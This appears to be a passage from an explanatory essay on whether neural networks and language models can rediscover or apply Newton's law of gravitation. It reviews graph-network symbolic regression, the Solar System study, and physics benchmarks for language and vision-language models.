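There is also good reason to expect the messages to represent forces. If two neighbours pull on a body, the total force is the sum of the two pulls, and the network likewise adds the two messages. Any mapping from messages to forces that preserves these sums for all combinations of neighbours must be linear. So if a message has only as many components as the force, it must equal the force apart from rotation, stretching and an added constant.

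The experiments mostly agreed with this. The table shows how well a linear function of the true force fits the largest message components (R²) in two-dimensional simulations.

| Simulated force | 100 components, no limit | 2 components | 100 components, penalty on their size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity-like, 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

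The networks that scored near zero may still contain the force. The fit predicts messages from forces, so it also fails when the largest message components carry other things besides the force. If a network predicts accelerations well, the net force must be recoverable from its summed messages in some form, and the limit on the messages makes the force easy to find.

For gravity in three dimensions, the search returned

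message ≈ (0.021 Δx − 0.077 Δy) m₂ / r³,

where Δx and Δy are the separations along two axes and m₂ is the mass of the attracting body. A separation divided by r³ weakens as 1/r², so this is Newton's law measured along one arbitrary direction. The search didn't always succeed, especially when the messages had too many active components.

### The Solar System from real data

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the real Solar System in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They used NASA's record of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals over 30 years. The network had to learn a force for each of the 465 pairs of bodies and, for each body, one fixed number that plays the role of its mass. It predicted accelerations with an error of about 0.2%, and the masses it learned were off by 9.1% on average.

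The team then searched for a formula that reproduced the network's forces. After more than a hundred million candidates, the best one was

F = −G M₁M₂ r / r³,

with r in the numerator standing for the vector between the two bodies. This is Newton's law of gravitation. When the team replaced the network's force function with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. The planets' predicted paths also became more accurate than the network's own, which had drifted off after several months.

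The designers built much of this law into the network. It divided the total force on each body by that body's mass-like number, which is Newton's second law. It computed one force for each pair and reversed its sign for the other body, which is Newton's third law. The network also received only the separations between bodies, and the designers rotated the data at random during training so that no direction would be special. With those symmetries, the force between two bodies has to point along the line between them. That left only the force's strength to be determined as a function of two masses and a distance.

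Even the dependence on distance was easy to infer from the training data, which included the accelerations. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and its acceleration is 27 times smaller. Since 5.2² is about 27, the data for these two planets are enough to suggest an inverse-square law.

| Study | What the designers supplied | What the data had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Iten and colleagues, Sun and Mars | Two variables that change by a fixed amount per week; circular orbits | How the variables relate to the observed directions |
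| Cranmer and colleagues | Influences that act between pairs and add up; limits on the messages; accelerations as targets | How the force depends on distance, mass and charge |
| Lemos and colleagues | The same pairwise structure, Newton's second and third laws, no special place or direction | The strength of the force and the mass of every body |

Lemos and colleagues accept the point, writing that their result was "only possible through the use of inductive biases". They argue that no one can discover a theory without assumptions, which is fair, since Newton also had his laws of motion when he worked out gravitation. The network also had to infer the masses from how the bodies disturb one another, which is a real achievement. But it is poor evidence that success at prediction leads to Newton's law by itself. Vafa and colleagues contrast it with their orbit transformer, which had none of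 these laws built in and did not yield the law of gravitation.

More recent work has removed some of the assumptions. *SymTorch* (2026) prunes unneeded message components during training, so researchers no longer need to know how many dimensions the system has, and it recovers force laws about as well as before. But according to *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025), automated formula searches still rely on experts to prepare the data, above all to choose the coordinates.

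### Language models that can recite the law

Language models, by contrast, can write out Newton's law of gravitation and explain it, but it is still unclear when they can use it.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test with three models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression on them did not recover Newton's law.

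The calculation is easy. In the team's example prompt, a planet at (−26.06, −7.01) has a value of 2.91 × 10⁻⁵, and its squared distance from the sun is 728. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 657, so under an inverse-square law the value should be 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ × 728/657, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

But the prompt called the values "outcomes" and never mentioned force. A model had to guess what physical quantity the values represented before it could apply any law, and then write out hundreds of numbers. The experiment shows that these models didn't recognise gravity in a column of figures on their own, but they might have succeeded if asked for the force.

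On ordinary exam questions, models now state physical laws and apply them almost equally well. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *DiscoverPhysics* that the best models score over 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions on which specialists score 65 to 74%. But the models have read many physics problems with their solutions, so several groups have built worlds with different laws, where remembered answers don't help. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses simulated rooms, one with normal physics and fourteen in which a single law is different.

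Wiemann and colleagues built 22 worlds in which, for example, gravity may weaken faster than it should or invisible particles may pull on visible ones. A model places test particles, receives noisy records of their paths and decides what to try next. At the end, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. It passes if the program's error is below 10% and the explanation scores at least 90% on a human-written checklist. The strongest of eleven models passed in about half of the worlds, and the models consistently failed when they had to infer something hidden.

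The model that submitted the most accurate predictions did not submit the best explanations. It also gained less from extra rounds of experiments, which Wiemann and colleagues interpret as a tendency to fit the data without revising its account of how the world works.

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) separated the steps involved in finding physical laws. A model reads ten to twelve everyday descriptions of events in an invented world and proposes rules. It then makes the rules precise, uses them to make numerical predictions for new cases, and reviews its own work. Each step starts in a fresh session that contains only the text from earlier steps. Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three worlds, with 15 runs per world. Six runs passed in a world where force equals mass times velocity, six in a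 world with Aristotle's physics, and none in "Decay World", which has unfamiliar laws in four areas.

In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to normal physics. The same kind of error is possible in the world where force equals mass times velocity. A ball with constant weight would fall at a constant speed there, so a drop from four times the height would take four times as long. Someone who answered "twice as long", which is correct on Earth, would get the direction right but the ratio wrong.

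The models failed to reason from a newly stated law. They went wrong by applying familiar physics where it doesn't hold, which is little evidence that they can't apply Newton's law. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the pass rates reflect the models of the first half of 2026, not a limit on what models can do.

### A vision encoder and the language model attached to it

A model can also have the relevant information in one of its parts but make little use of it in its answers. Models that answer questions about videos usually combine a vision encoder, which turns the frames into activations, with a language model that receives them and writes the answer. *Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) tested such models on judging whether videos of simulated scenes were plausible. Some videos showed physically impossible events, such as a dropped ball stopping in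 mid-air. No model exceeded 54% accuracy, where guessing gives 50% and people reach about 80%.

The team then trained probes on the activations of the openly available models. On the vision encoder of the largest InternVL 2.5 model, a probe separated plausible from implausible videos with 85% accuracy. In all nine models, probes did worse on the language model's last layer, even when the prompt stated the rule that a dropped ball should reach the floor. Ballout and colleagues conclude that the weak point is the connection between vision and language.

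The comparison favours the vision encoder because each probe was a small neural network trained on about 3,300 labelled videos from the same 16 scenes it was tested on. A probe could learn what an impossible video looks like in each scene without any general idea of plausibility. The language model had no such training. On a more realistic set of videos, probes on both parts did no better than chance, so the vision encoder had no useful information to pass on, or at least none that these probes could find.

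Accuracy also depended on how the answer was obtained. Asked which way a ball was rolling, the largest Qwen 2.5 VL model was right 99.4% of the time when its answer was taken from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, but only 52.5% of the time when it wrote freely. Some of the failures on plausibility may likewise come from how a model produces its answer. Probes on the language model's last layer also beat chance, so the models' activations contained information that their yes-or-no answers did not reflect.

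Results for newer models are mixed. *NewtPhys* (2026) tests 66 models and ranks GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 highest, but finds that even they struggle with basic physical quantities in images. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (2026) tracks scores on a test in which a ball rolls down over obstacles into one of three containers. The best score rose from under 50% in April 2025 to 91% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The researchers then altered the pictures as a control and concluded that the models were using a shortcut.

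### What stating the law adds

A formula extracted from a network can remain accurate on cases where the network does not. Cranmer and colleagues also trained a graph network to predict how much matter surrounds clumps of dark matter in a simulated universe. They left the densest 20% of cases out of the training and then extracted a formula from the network. The formula was more accurate than the network on the omitted cases.

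| Predictor | Average error on the training cases | Average error on the densest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on familiar cases and much more accurate on new ones. It has only a few adjustable constants, so it couldn't fit the peculiarities of the training data. But a short formula can still be inaccurate. The range formula, for example, badly overestimates how far a well-hit baseball flies because it ignores air resistance.

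A stated law is also easier to check. A reader can quickly see that three of the five formulas from the orbit network leave out distance, while finding that out from the network alone would take many test cases. People still have to check the law, though. In Zhang's experiment, the model's own review missed the error in at least two-thirds of the runs that contained one.

The Solar System study gives the best example of a law explaining a network's errors. The network's mass estimates were worst for bodies such as Mercury, Venus and some small moons, and the reason wasn't clear from its weights. The formula shows that a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so its mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies, and Mercury and Venus have no moons to pull on. The law therefore explains which masses the data can't determine, and it also suggests observations that would determine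 them, such as the path of a spacecraft flying close by.
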